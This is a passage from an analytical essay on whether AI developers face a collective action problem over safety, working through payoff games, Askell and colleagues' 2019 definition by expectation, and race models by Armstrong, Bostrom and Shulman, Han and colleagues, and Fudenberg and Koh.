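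None of this works in every collective action problem. In the earlier five-developer prisoner's dilemma, a developer always loses 2 by cooperating, so no number of cooperators can make it worthwhile for the rest to join. In the threshold game, a developer gains 6 by cooperating when exactly two others do, but loses 4 when three do. Two committed developers could therefore make it worthwhile for one more to join, but each of the remaining three would hope that another would join instead.

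### Sorting the problems by what goes wrong

The political scientist Katharina Holzinger used a still wider definition, which covers any difficulty that strategic interaction creates for people pursuing a joint gain. She distinguished five types in *The Problems of Collective Action* (2003). Her *Inequality in Collective Action Problems* (2012) explains how they follow from a count of all the basic games for two players. If each player has two choices and ranks the four outcomes without ties, there are 576 combinations of rankings. Only 78 differ in more than their labels, and 22 of those are harmless. The other 56 divide as follows.

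| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Number of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The only equilibrium is efficient but unequal | One partner does all the housework | 31 |
| Defection | Both players prefer another outcome to the only equilibrium | Prisoner's dilemma | 4 |
| Coordination | There are two equilibria, and the players may miss the better one | Assurance game | 6 |
| Disagreement | There are two equilibria, and each player prefers a different one | Chicken | 6 |
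| Instability | Whatever the two choose, one of them wants to change | One player wants to match the other, who wants to differ | 9 |

Only four of the 56 games are dilemmas of the kind the strict definition is based on. Holzinger points out that this doesn't show such dilemmas are rare in life, because nobody knows how often each game occurs.

This definition is wide enough to cover the housework example, in which the partner who cares more about a clean flat ends up cleaning it and the other enjoys the result. Neither partner can be made better off without making the other worse off, so neither Elster nor Taylor would see a collective action problem. Holzinger does, because the partner who cleans may become fed up and stop, which leaves both with a dirty flat. She cites experiments in which people turned down unequal offers at a cost to themselves. Something similar could happen with a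 developer that gains enough from its own safety work to do it alone, while its rivals benefit without contributing.

The types are useful mainly for choosing remedies. Holzinger, in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response* (2003), argues that different games need different institutions. In a coordination problem, the players need to form the same expectation. In a disagreement problem, they can still dispute whose preferred equilibrium to choose, even after long discussion. She accepts that two-player games greatly simplify most real cases. The threshold game among five developers has features of both types, because the developers have to coordinate to form a group of three and will disagree about who should be in it.

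By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition excludes pure coordination problems, such as that of the two friends at different cathedrals. This exclusion depends on separating people's interests from their momentary preferences, since the friends do prefer different things while they are walking. Some cases combine a coordination problem with conflicting interests. In Hobbes's theory, for example, everyone needs to settle on one sovereign, but different people would do better under different sovereigns.

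Even the widest of these definitions assumes that the people who choose would gain from choosing differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with climate change. Nations last long enough to suffer from their own emissions, so they can face a collective action problem. Rich people who are old today may not face one, because most of the harm will fall on others and they might not benefit even if their whole generation cut its emissions. Likewise, AI companies might not face a collective action problem if the harm from unsafe products fell only on outsiders.

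The table applies the strict definition, Elster's weak definition and Taylor's definition to the three two-player games. It also includes the threshold game, because the strict and weak definitions always give the same result with only two players. The assurance game fits none of the three definitions, although the 2019 wording can include it when developers expect one another to abstain.

| Game | Strict definition | Elster's weak definition | Taylor's definition |
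|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | No, cooperating is best if the rival abstains | No, going first pays | Yes, both may rationally abstain |
| Assurance game | No, cooperating is best if the rival cooperates | No, leaving joint cooperation doesn't pay | No, on the assumption that rational players reach the better equilibrium |
| Threshold game with five developers | No, cooperating is best if exactly two others do | Yes | Yes |

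## The definition by expectation and its use for AI companies

Askell and colleagues use their definition in an argument about AI companies. The argument starts with a single company and its customers, and rivals come in later.

### One company's reasons to be careful

A company without competitors would still have reasons to make its AI safe. Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or don't buy it, accidents damage the company's reputation, and injured people sue. Regulators may also step in. If everybody knew exactly how much harm a product would do, these pressures might be enough to get the company to make it safe.

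Askell and colleagues think the pressures are weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, much as passengers can't judge the software in an aircraft. The developer may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. When a court uses a biased tool to assess defendants before trial, for example, the bias harms the defendants rather than the court.

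Lawsuits are also a limited deterrent, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion has as much to lose from a $10 billion accident as from a $1 trillion one, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger one.

Regulation could fill these gaps, but regulators need detailed technical knowledge to do it well, companies can move abroad, and rules may come too late if AI advances fast. Hardly any regulation was aimed at AI in 2019, but there is more now. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the European Union's AI Act, which sets evaluation, mitigation and reporting requirements for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists harm to outsiders among the reasons companies may do too little, and gives the example of non-consensual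 intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer does not.

Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they often assume it for simplicity and as a worst case, since other motives mostly favour caution. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, presumably because a company that thinks its rivals care only about profit has less reason to trust them.

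So far there is no collective action problem. A company that doesn't pay for the harm it does to outsiders has a reason to be careless even if it has no rivals, and it may be content with the result.

### What competition adds

A company will spend on safety only as long as the next dollar does it more good there than elsewhere. Once it has rivals, and being first is worth more than being second, speed becomes more valuable and the company spends less on safety. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its chance of winning rises and the others' chances fall. They can regain their positions by cutting their testing too. In the worst case, this race to the bottom continues until winning is barely worthwhile, even counting the customers, data and staff that the winner attracts.

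If all the companies cut safety work equally, their order in the race stays about the same and every system is riskier. A company might even release a system it considers worse than nothing if it thinks a rival's would be worse still.

The argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Askell and colleagues also apply it to companies that compete indefinitely to stay ahead, provided that several are close together and none has an entrenched lead. A leader far ahead of the rest has less reason to trade safety for speed.

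Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have kept safety above a minimum. That fits the industry's history, since approval before sale became mandatory only after a 1937 disaster with the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

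A race to the bottom is a collective action problem for the companies only if they would prefer the safer outcome. Askell and colleagues believe that many would. They mention that companies have set up safety teams, helped to write ethical principles and sometimes asked for regulation, as Microsoft did for facial recognition. Asking for binding rules is better evidence of this preference than writing principles, because the rules would also bind the company that asks, but a company can have other reasons for asking. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slower development in September 2026, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

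### The definition and its test

Askell and colleagues write that in a collective action problem each agent "believes it is in their interest to defect". In a footnote, they change the condition in Elster's strict definition from "regardless of what others do" to "given what we expect others will do". Every case that meets the strict definition also meets this one, because a choice that is best whatever others do is best given any expectation about what they will do.

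Another footnote turns the definition into arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will cooperate, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the payoffs as before. The company should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is the company's average payoff from cooperating, and the right side is its average payoff from abstaining. Two companies have a collective action problem if cooperating is irrational for each, even though each would get more if both cooperated than if both abstained.

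In the prisoner's dilemma (a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1), the expected payoff is 3*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + 1 from defecting, so no value of *p* is high enough to make cooperating the better choice. In the assurance game (a = 4, b = 0, c = 3, d = 2), the trust threshold is two thirds. Two companies therefore have a collective action problem if each sees a 60 percent chance that the other will cooperate. If both estimates rise to 70 percent, the problem disappears, even though the market and the technology are the same.

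In Chicken (a = 3, b = 2, c = 4, d = 1), by contrast, the company should cooperate only if *p* is below one half, because its expected payoff is *p* + 2 from cooperating and 3*p* + 1 from abstaining. Trust can therefore lead to a worse outcome in this game. If two companies each put the chance that the other will cooperate at 80 percent, both abstain and get 1. If each puts it at 30 percent, both cooperate and get 3.

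A change in the payoffs can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose customers begin to leave a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful, so that *c* falls from 5 to 2. If the rival cooperates, the company now does better by cooperating too (3 against 2). If the rival abstains, the company still does better by abstaining (1 against 0). It should therefore cooperate if 3*p* exceeds *p* + 1, so the trust threshold is one half. If *c* had fallen only to 2.5, the threshold would be two thirds.

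A fine of more than 2 for abstaining, by contrast, lowers *d* as well as *c*, so trust no longer matters.

| Game | The company should cooperate if | The companies have a collective action problem if |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Never | Always |
| Assurance game | *p* is above 2/3 | Both put *p* below 2/3 |
| Chicken | *p* is below 1/2 | Both put *p* above 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with *c* cut from 5 to 2 | *p* is above 1/2 | Both put *p* below 1/2 |

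### The five factors

The inequality has five quantities that someone could try to change, and Askell and colleagues name a factor for each. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary by Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark.

| Factor | Change that favours cooperation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose how much they invest in safety |
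| Shared Upside | *a* rises | Good safety norms, set early, prevent failures and misuse |
| Low Exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the EU, so those that switched had little to fear from one that didn't |
| Low Advantage | *c* falls | A company that ignored the USB standard would make connectors that don't fit most devices |
| Shared Downside | *d* falls | Failures damage public trust in the whole industry |

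In a footnote in the 2019 paper, two of these factors are backwards: a company's reason to cooperate is said to grow as *c* rises and as *b* falls. But in the paper's payoff table, *b* is what the company gets by cooperating alone and *c* is what it gets by abstaining alone, so the inequality implies that the reason grows as *b* rises and as *c* falls. The inequality and the list of factors in the main text are correct, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the error.

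Trust strengthens the reason to cooperate only if *a* + *d* is greater than *b* + *c*. Askell and colleagues say that it does so except in games like Chicken, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, but the prisoner's dilemma above is also an exception. The sums there are 4 and 5, so more trust makes abstaining more tempting. A company gains 1 by abstaining if it is sure its rival will abstain, and 2 if it is sure its rival will cooperate.

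Which of the other factors helps most depends on the game. In the assurance game, improving any of the four payoffs by 1 lowers the trust threshold from two thirds to one half. Improving *a* or *c* by 2 lowers it to 40 percent. Improving *b* or *d* by 2 removes it, because a careful company then does no worse than a careless one even if its rival abstains. So when companies deeply distrust each other, protecting the careful one from losses may help most. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes such a step, in which the first laboratory discloses how it governs itself but reveals nothing about its capabilities and doesn't have to slow down.

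In the prisoner's dilemma, changing *b* or *d* isn't enough. Suppose an accident lowers each company's payoff by 4 only if both abstain. Then *d* falls from 1 to −3, and a company does better to cooperate if its rival abstains. But if its rival cooperates, the company still does better to abstain, getting 5 instead of 3. The game is now Chicken, in which each company prefers to abstain while the other cooperates.

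If instead one careless company is enough to cause the accident, *b*, *c* and *d* all fall by 4, to −4, 1 and −3, and the game becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of one third. Fudenberg and Koh use a much richer model, in which the more advanced company determines the danger for both. They also find a middle range of risk in which either racing or restraint can sustain itself.

If the expected loss were small, however, abstaining would still be dominant, for example if the accident cost each company 1 instead of 4. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes frontier developers in similar terms. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but each still has a strong incentive to cut corners because most of the cost would fall on its competitors.

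Making joint cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs so that *a* exceeds *c*, so the factors that matter are Shared Upside and Low Advantage. The size of the winner's prize matters a great deal in the formal model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination.

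### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies that they consider "robustly desirable" because each should help with at least one factor and is unlikely to harm the others much.

One strategy is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. Some people wrongly think that they can ignore the risks of AI, or that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. Others look only at relative gains, which can prevent cooperation even in the assurance game. In that game, a company that cares only about its lead over its rival scores 0 if both cooperate or both abstain, 3 if it abstains alone and −3 if it cooperates alone. Abstaining is then dominant, and joint cooperation is no better for the company than joint abstention. Askell and colleagues therefore warn against needlessly adversarial talk about AI development, which could help bring about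 the hostility it describes.

Companies can also do research together. Askell and colleagues suggest common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research and joint defences against the misuse of synthetic media. Trade secrets, security and antitrust law limit this cooperation, but unlike talking, it can make safety cheaper. In the earlier example of five developers, safety work cost 4 and brought 2 to the developer that did it. If joint research cut the cost to less than 2, each developer would do the work whatever it expected the others to do.

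Openness, the third strategy, lets companies see whether their rivals are keeping their word. A company can explain its decisions about what to release, let outsiders visit its laboratory or pay people to find faults in its systems. Askell and colleagues don't want everything to be open, because some information is private or easy to misuse. They prefer companies to open up gradually and in turn, so that each risks little at any step.

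The last strategy is to reward high standards and penalise low ones. Governments, investors, customers and the companies themselves can do this with praise and criticism, money or law. Companies that behave well could, for example, get early access to the newest computing hardware.

A payment from one company to another can help when not everyone would gain from cooperation. Suppose that moving from joint abstention to joint cooperation raises one company's payoff from 1 to 6 but lowers the other's from 2 to 1. The first clause of the definition then fails, because the second company prefers joint abstention. But if the first company pays the second 2, they end up with 4 and 3, and both are better off than if they had abstained. Askell and colleagues mention this sort of bargaining and agreements to share the economic gains of whoever wins the race.

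### A problem that depends on beliefs

Under the definition by expectation, one industry can have a collective action problem while another with identical payoffs does not, only because companies in the first expect less cooperation from each other. A false rumour that a rival has stopped testing can create the problem, and a phone call correcting the rumour can end it. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the problem exists, because a company's expectations are private and can change from week to week.

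One answer is that companies act on what they expect, and those that abstain because of a false belief still get the worse outcome. The belief may also soon become true. Two companies that each give the other a 60 percent chance of cooperating will both abstain in the assurance game. After seeing the other abstain, each will put the chance lower next time. Askell and colleagues describe such cycles of distrust, as well as cycles in which one company's visible trust gives the other a reason to trust it in return.

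A company can also be mistaken about the payoffs. It may think that abstaining alone would bring it 5, when it would bring only 2 because latecomers would catch up so quickly. The company then believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is in an assurance game. The main text's phrase about what each agent "believes" covers this case, and Askell and colleagues accept that correcting the mistake can solve the problem. The first-mover advantage they assume could itself be such a mistake, since they cite research finding that latecomers often do better.

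This makes the strategy of promoting accurate beliefs riskier than it sounds. It helps when rivals are more likely to cooperate than companies think. But a company in the assurance game that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to cooperate will cooperate, and it will stop if it learns that the true figure is 50 percent. Openness carries the same risk. Both strategies are still worth pursuing if companies are more suspicious of each other than they should be, but whether they are is a factual question that the definition doesn't settle.

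The test also leaves a gap because it requires cooperating to be irrational for both companies. Suppose that in the assurance game the first company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the second will cooperate, while the second thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the first will. The first cooperates and gets 0, and the second abstains and gets 3, though each would have got 4 if both had cooperated. By the test they have no collective action problem, because cooperating was rational for the first company given what it expected. It would be more natural to say that they have one and that it has hurt the more trusting company.

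Critics could also object that the definition covers both problems that need enforcement and problems that need only assurance. Someone who hears that AI companies have a collective action problem in the 2019 sense doesn't yet know whether the companies need a law or only a meeting where they can assure each other that they will cooperate.

Elster's strict definition would make this distinction, but only by excluding the assurance game. The wider definition can recover it if we also ask whether a company would cooperate when certain that its rivals would. If it would, *a* is higher than *c* and assurance can be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, draw a similar distinction for agreements between states. Verification shows each side what the other is doing but does not change the payoffs, as a binding commitment does.

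### Two companies, one round and two choices

Askell and colleagues concede that their model is simple. It treats responsibility as a yes-or-no matter. It also leaves out the possibility that a company misreads what a rival has done, or that an agreement is too vague for companies to tell whether anyone has broken it.

A company can also abstain without meaning to, because it doesn't foresee the consequences of doing too little safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the hypothetical example of a startup founder who doesn't mind losing money, is sure of having solved the problem of aligning superhuman AI with human values, and releases it despite all warnings. This founder doesn't see the release as abstaining, and neither more trust in rivals nor a smaller prize would change the decision.

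The assumption of a single round matters more. Real companies interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and punish those who break it. Askell and colleagues therefore think their model errs towards pessimism. They make an exception for very fast progress, which could leave companies so little time to respond to each other that the race would resemble a single round. Repetition also helps little if companies can't find out what their rivals did last time. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them.

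A game can also be a dilemma as a whole even if no single round looks like one. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes, two careful players get 1 point each per round and two careless players get 2, so in any one round they gain nothing by both being careful. But carelessness adds to a player's risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each. Two careless players can expect 68 each if nothing goes wrong, but less than 59 once the risk exceeds about 13 percent, which makes the race as a whole a dilemma.

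Askell and colleagues don't list the restriction to two companies among these shortcomings, although they ask in their conclusion how the number of developers might matter. With more companies, each has to estimate how many others will cooperate. In the earlier assurance game with four rivals, a company that needs all of them to cooperate can easily have too little confidence that they will to cooperate itself.

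Brundage and colleagues also argue that wide participation in safety audits can discourage companies from cutting corners for a short-term advantage. If only some companies take part, the responsible ones pay for the audits and fall behind, and the public is still exposed to the least careful. But some benefits don't require everyone to take part. Even a few audited companies can learn from one another's mistakes, and an audit can help a company win over cautious customers. If a company gains enough customers this way, *b* may be no lower than *d*, in which case the company can go first without ending up worse off.

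### Which game AI companies are in

Later writers have taken up the idea of a collective action problem among AI developers, but they disagree about which game it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a cautious view, similar to the 2019 one. It says that expectations about competitors may lead a developer to deploy earlier or test less, and that "under some conditions" this becomes a collective action problem, which liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems could prevent.

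*Who Can Say No?* explains the difficulty in terms of power. Each company can slow itself down but not the others, and one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. This means *b* is low, as it is in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. To tell which game the companies are in, we need to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals would hold back.

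According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a developer would speed up whatever the others did. If the others restrain themselves, the first developer to reach advanced capabilities may capture the whole market, and if they don't, restraint means obsolescence. This is the strict definition applied to AI. The argument is plausible for the case where the others don't restrain themselves, but it needs more support for the case where they do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also holds that the risks of powerful AI affect everyone regardless of who builds it, so a developer that speeds up alone is exposed to them too. Speeding up is dominant only if the prize outweighs that extra risk.

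Other writers have disputed the same step for states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing and rejects it, partly because racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, would create such a danger of war and loss of control that each state would rather hold back if the other did. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

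In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table as printed, a state does better to cooperate whatever the other does, so its choice doesn't depend on trust. The two outcomes in which only one state cooperates appear to have been swapped. Swapping them back gives a = 10, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, and a trust threshold of only one ninth. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect.

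That depends heavily on *b*. They assume that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case outcome, and if *b* were −50, the threshold would be about 86 percent. They could reply that a race is nearly as bad, so *d* is also very low. With *d* at −49, the threshold would again be one ninth. An optimistic conclusion therefore requires both that joint restraint be much better than a race and that a race be almost as bad as being the only one to hold back.

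Some of the disagreement is about words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates race dynamics, in which competition directly undermines safety, from collective action problems, in which cooperation fails and companies leave safety work to others. In the 2019 paper, the race to the bottom is a collective action problem. The separation is useful because companies can underinvest in a common safety tool even if none is racing. But the 2019 definition covers both cases if every company would rather they all took care over safety than all neglected it, and each expects to do better by neglecting it.

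Whether AI companies face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma matters for proposals that build on the 2019 paper. Felstead quotes the paper's definition in arguing that the United States should make it legally safer for AI companies to work together on safety. His examples include sharing incident reports and agreeing to pause development when a system crosses a danger threshold. In an assurance game, sharing information might raise trust enough for companies to keep a pause agreement on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, permission to make the agreement would not be enough, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

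## What race models say about cutting safety

A race between AI companies may meet the strict definition or only the definition by expectation, depending on whether a company gains by cutting safety even when its rivals stay careful. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models of technology races that let us work out the answer.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has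 a 20 percent chance of causing one.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ reflects how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities are close together and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

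Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams have the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

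With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, since it wins half the time and its AI avoids disaster in half of those wins. With complete safety, it would be 0.5.

Suppose the rival keeps complete safety and the team cuts to 0.8. The team now wins unless its capability is more than 0.2 below the rival's, so it wins 68 percent of the time. Its payoff is 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54, compared with 0.5 if it also keeps complete safety. If the rival cuts to 0.8 as well, the team gets 0.40 by matching the cut and 0.32 by staying completely safe. Cutting to 0.8 therefore gives the team a higher payoff in both cases, but both teams get less when both cut than when both stay completely safe, so the choice between the two levels is a prisoner's dilemma.

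However, a team that makes a deep cut, to 0.5, against a completely safe rival would have done better not to cut. It wins 88 percent of the time, but its AI then works only half the time, so its payoff is 0.44. The table shows these payoffs with the same letters as before, along with the results for teams with half the enmity.

| Enmity | Safety cut to | Both careful (a) | Careful alone (b) | Cuts alone (c) | Both cut (d) | Game |
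|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 | Assurance game, trust threshold 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Assurance game, trust threshold 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Assurance game, trust threshold 11% |

So the answer depends partly on the size of the cut. When teams can choose any safety level, a team's best level depends on its rival's. At an enmity of 1, the best reply is 0.82 to a completely safe rival, 0.5 to a rival at 0.5, and one third to a rival that takes no precautions. If both teams start at complete safety and keep replying to each other's last choice, they move to 0.82, then 0.70, then 0.62, and approach 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. Neither team would cut straight to 0.5 while the other was completely safe, but each small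 cut benefits the team that makes it.

At an enmity of 0.5, a team facing a completely safe rival doesn't benefit from even a small cut in safety, and both teams remain completely safe in equilibrium. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad it is to lose to a rival whose AI works, compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. A company that expected to suffer more than its rivals from its own disaster would have more reason to be careful.

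### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and teams that know everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks. The most capable team still wins, so disaster is most likely when even the best team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If it took more precautions than its lead allows, the second team would gain by cutting safety and overtaking it.

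The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on the numbers.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 80, 83 and 83 percent. But if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

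Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to this model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, so a small lead improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race decisive if small leads matter a great deal, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their illustration, public knowledge becomes riskier once a lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

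When states learn each other's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm of not knowing a rival's capability. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

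Their other main example is weaker because it concerns publishing results, which is not a safety precaution. They note that physicists still published important results on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and became secretive once success looked closer. That fits the claim that people race harder when effort pays off more reliably.

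These results complicate Askell and colleagues' case for openness. Information about a company's precautions can raise its rivals' trust, but information about its capabilities may show them that the race is close. A company could disclose its precautions without disclosing its capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness contribute to the disaster, as it might if both sides run risky tests. Each side then benefits less from its own caution and takes fewer precautions. If nobody knows either side's capability, enmity is 1, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted, as long as that level is below complete safety.

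### When skipping safety is a dilemma

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between companies over many rounds. A company that pays for safety moves at normal speed. One that skips this expense moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is split if companies tie.

Consider a race that is short enough for the prize to outweigh everything earned along the way. Han and colleagues average the payoffs over the rounds, so finishing sooner is itself valuable. If carelessness makes a company 50 percent faster and *r* is the chance that it loses everything, the payoffs in prizes are roughly as follows:

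- two careful companies get 0.5 each
- a careful company facing a careless one gets 0
- a careless company facing a careful one gets 1.5(1 − *r*)
- two careless companies get 0.75(1 − *r*) each.

If *r* is below 33 percent, both companies do better when both are careless, so there is no collective action problem between them. From 33 to 67 percent, both would do better if both were careful, but each does better by being careless whatever its rival does. Above 67 percent, a company does better by being careful if its rival is careful, which makes the game an assurance game. These thresholds depend on how much speed a company gains by skipping safety.

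| Speed gained by skipping safety | Companies prefer that all skip it | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Risk below 9% | 9–55% | Above 55% |
| 50% | Risk below 33% | 33–67% | Above 67% |
| 100% | Risk below 50% | 50–75% | Above 75% |

Han and colleagues place one of the boundaries elsewhere. Their companies imitate whichever behaviour has been more successful, and at a speed gain of 50 percent they become careful only when the risk exceeds 78 percent, the point at which the trust threshold is one half. Between 67 and 78 percent, each company would be careful if it were confident enough that the other would be too, but that confidence would have to exceed 50 percent. The range in which Han and colleagues recommend regulation, from 33 to 78 percent, includes both a prisoner's dilemma and the harder part of an assurance game. This range grows when more companies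 take part.

They warn that regulation outside this range can do harm. When the goal is far off and the profits of each round matter more than the prize for reaching it, the companies in their model tend to be careful without pressure, sometimes more careful than is best for them. But their measure of welfare counts only the companies' payoffs. If carelessness also endangers the public, a race in which all the companies prefer to skip safety may be the one that most needs regulation.

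*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models larger populations, such as AI researchers deciding whether to follow ethical guidelines. Each person who follows them gives something up, but if too few members of a group do so, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have. In simulations of 100 people who tend to copy those who do better, some parameter values lead the population to settle only where nearly everyone abstains, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while others add a second stable state in which some people cooperate and others abstain.

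Cooperation does best when it requires little sacrifice, the groups are small and the perceived danger is high. The effect of group size is encouraging for an industry with only a few leading developers, but the effect of perceived danger is harder to use. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. But if a few companies need to trust what they tell one another, an exaggeration that comes to light could reduce cooperation more than it had increased it.

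### Races without a finish line

In the two models that Fudenberg and Koh published in 2026, companies earn profits continuously, with no final prize, and a disaster would end everyone's profits.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop developing a technology and keep what they have, but can't start again. At each moment, a company compares the growth in profit from going further with the danger of doing so. In one example, a company's market share depends on its lead. If a lead made no difference, the companies would stop after 1.0 units of time. With a moderately strong effect, they stop after 3.5, when the danger at each moment is more than two and a half times as great. Until then, a company gains by continuing whatever its rival does. After that, it wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

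The same two companies can be in different games as development becomes more dangerous. While it is fairly safe, competition keeps both companies going. Once it is dangerous enough, each is willing to stop if it is sure the other will, and both do stop if each can see immediately when the other has. If detection is slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each company thinks it too likely that its rival is irrational and will never stop.

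In the other model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which the companies advance no faster than safety research does. Which of these can last depends on three numbers: α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a share of the highest possible development speed.

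If the danger, measured as a rate, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing can last. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last and permanent racing can't. Between these limits, either can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both companies would prefer pacing, but a leader whose rival is certain to keep racing does slightly worse by slowing down. In the example, it would get 0.340 by waiting for the rival to catch up and 0.345 by racing on.

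Below the lower limit, the companies earn more when both race than when both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the public thinks of the result. If each company sees the other's progress immediately, pacing can last whenever both prefer it. Secrecy can change that, but only when the danger is moderate and new capabilities stay hidden long enough.

Faster safety research also helps. If the danger is constant once development gets ahead of safety, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two limits to 0.2 and 0.4. A danger of 0.45, previously too low for pacing to last, would then be high enough to rule out permanent racing.

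### A shared catastrophe or a winner who takes most

Katzke and Futerman argue that states are in an assurance game. They reason that a state would race only if it believed that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. But in that case its adversary might attack before losing the race, losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war, and the few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

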